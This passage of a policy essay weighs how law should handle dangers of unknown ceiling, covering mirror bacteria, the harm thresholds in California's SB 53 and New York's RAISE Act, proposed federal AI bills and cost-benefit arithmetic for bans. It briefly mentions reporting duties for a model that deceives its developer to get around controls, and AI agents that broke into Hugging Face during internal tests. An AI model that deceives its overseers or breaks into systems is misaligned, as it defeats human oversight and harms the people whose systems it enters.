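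Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss mirror bacteria, and viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them. If mirror bacteria could find enough food outdoors, they might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. Response and resilience would then do little, so g and e could both be high. That leaves prevention as the layer to strengthen, and it requires giving up unusually little at this stage because nobody depends on mirror bacteria.

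The warning about mirror life by 38 scientists in December 2024 has held up so far. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that researchers in many countries have taken up the question. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the biologist John Glass, who said that pretty much everyone agrees. Mirror organisms were still hypothetical in July 2026. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create them in 10 to 30 years.

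People who agree on the goal have not settled what to forbid. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who want to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. These molecules cannot reproduce, so the harm they could do is limited. A mirror ribosome, the machine that a cell uses to build proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce but would also bring scientists closer to building a mirror cell. A ban on living mirror cells alone would give up few benefits, but it might allow research that comes very close to something that could cause irreversible harm. A ban on mirror ribosomes would leave a wider safety margin but give up more of the benefits.

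Ten to thirty years is also a long adaptation buffer, which researchers could use to look for drugs that kill mirror bacteria. But a drug that cures patients would not clear the bacteria from the soil. Ireland notes that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Voluntary restraint would not stop someone who wants to use mirror bacteria as a weapon, and tools that make them easier to create will let more people try.

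### Harm thresholds in AI law

AI laws set far lower thresholds than Bostrom's. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that an AI model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion, and the state later rewrote the act to follow California's more closely. NotPetya did about $10 billion in damage, ten times the dollar threshold. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization, 15 percent of humanity, is about 25 million times as many people as California's.

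A low threshold makes sense for a law meant to help people learn, because incidents that kill 50 people are much more common than ones that kill millions. If regulators waited for the larger ones, they would have almost nothing to study. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Some near misses count as critical safety incidents. For example, a developer must report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test for such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

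Fifteen days is reasonable for a flaw that engineers can repair, but slow for harm that multiplies. If the number of people carrying a germ doubles every five days, it would grow eightfold in fifteen days. Within New York's 72-hour limit, it would grow by about 50 percent.

Reports also come too late if society cannot recover from the first incident. This is the main argument for requiring approval before release. In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer compared several federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but not set binding federal safety standards. Neither bill had become law by then.

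Requiring approval before release would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still in a company's internal tests. A model that could do irreversible harm would need a check before training or testing, when it first gains the dangerous ability.

A single threshold for "catastrophic" risk also treats a model that could help kill 60 people the same as one that could help kill everyone. Lawmakers could keep the low threshold for reports and add a second test for approval, based on the most harm a model could do. A developer whose model could do only limited harm would then only have to report what went wrong. Someone would have to estimate the most harm each model could do, which is often the hardest part.

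### When nobody knows the ceiling

People often have to decide before they know whether a danger is bounded. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the odds. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new technology could end civilization, and a 5 percent chance that someone would use it that way if it could. Counting only 100 years of world output, at about $120 trillion a year, the expected loss is

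1/1,000 × 5/100 × $12,000 trillion = $600 billion.

Suppose a ban removes the whole danger and costs $20 billion a year in lost benefits. If the expected loss without the ban is $600 billion, the ban is worth keeping for up to 30 years. If the chance that the technology could end civilization is one in a million, the expected loss is $600 million, which justifies the ban for only about 11 days. A better estimate of the ceiling on harm can therefore be worth far more than a better estimate of the ban's cost.

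Some features of a danger help us judge whether its harm is bounded, even when nobody can estimate the maximum. A weapon that copies itself or spreads before anyone can notice deserves more caution than one whose effects fade with distance. Trial and error is easier to justify if experts can name a specific limit, such as the energy in a warhead, and that limit holds against an attacker trying to get around it. The absence of a past disaster is only weak evidence that a danger is bounded.

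Mistaken caution deprives people of possible benefits until someone corrects the mistake. In 1974 biologists who had learned to combine genes from different species asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments, because nobody knew whether the new organisms would be dangerous. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next several years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. The pause delayed some research but did not prevent benefits such as insulin made by modified bacteria, which the government approved in 1982.

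That mistake did little harm because the experiments resumed under strict conditions and produced evidence. Under a complete ban, people may never learn that the forbidden technology would have been safe. Restrictions can also weaken defenses. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of strong encryption and wanted a way to read private messages. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that encryption later became the basis of secure online banking and shopping. If the controls had lasted, many people would have been more vulnerable to theft.

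Permitting something by mistake is a minor error if the harm turns out to be bounded, the victims can recover and engineers can repair the flaw. It is a much more serious error if the maximum possible harm was greater than anyone thought. Some permissions also can't be reversed even before an attack, such as permission to release a model that thousands of people then download.

Some measures are worth taking whether or not a danger is bounded. Clean indoor air reduces ordinary flu, and an offline backup is as useful after a fire as after an attack. A government that doubts whether a danger is bounded can also restrict the one step that would be hardest to reverse, fund research on the maximum possible harm, and set a date on which the restriction ends unless the evidence supports renewing it. The date limits how long a needless restriction lasts, but it also means that a restriction can expire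 merely because people have lost interest in the danger.
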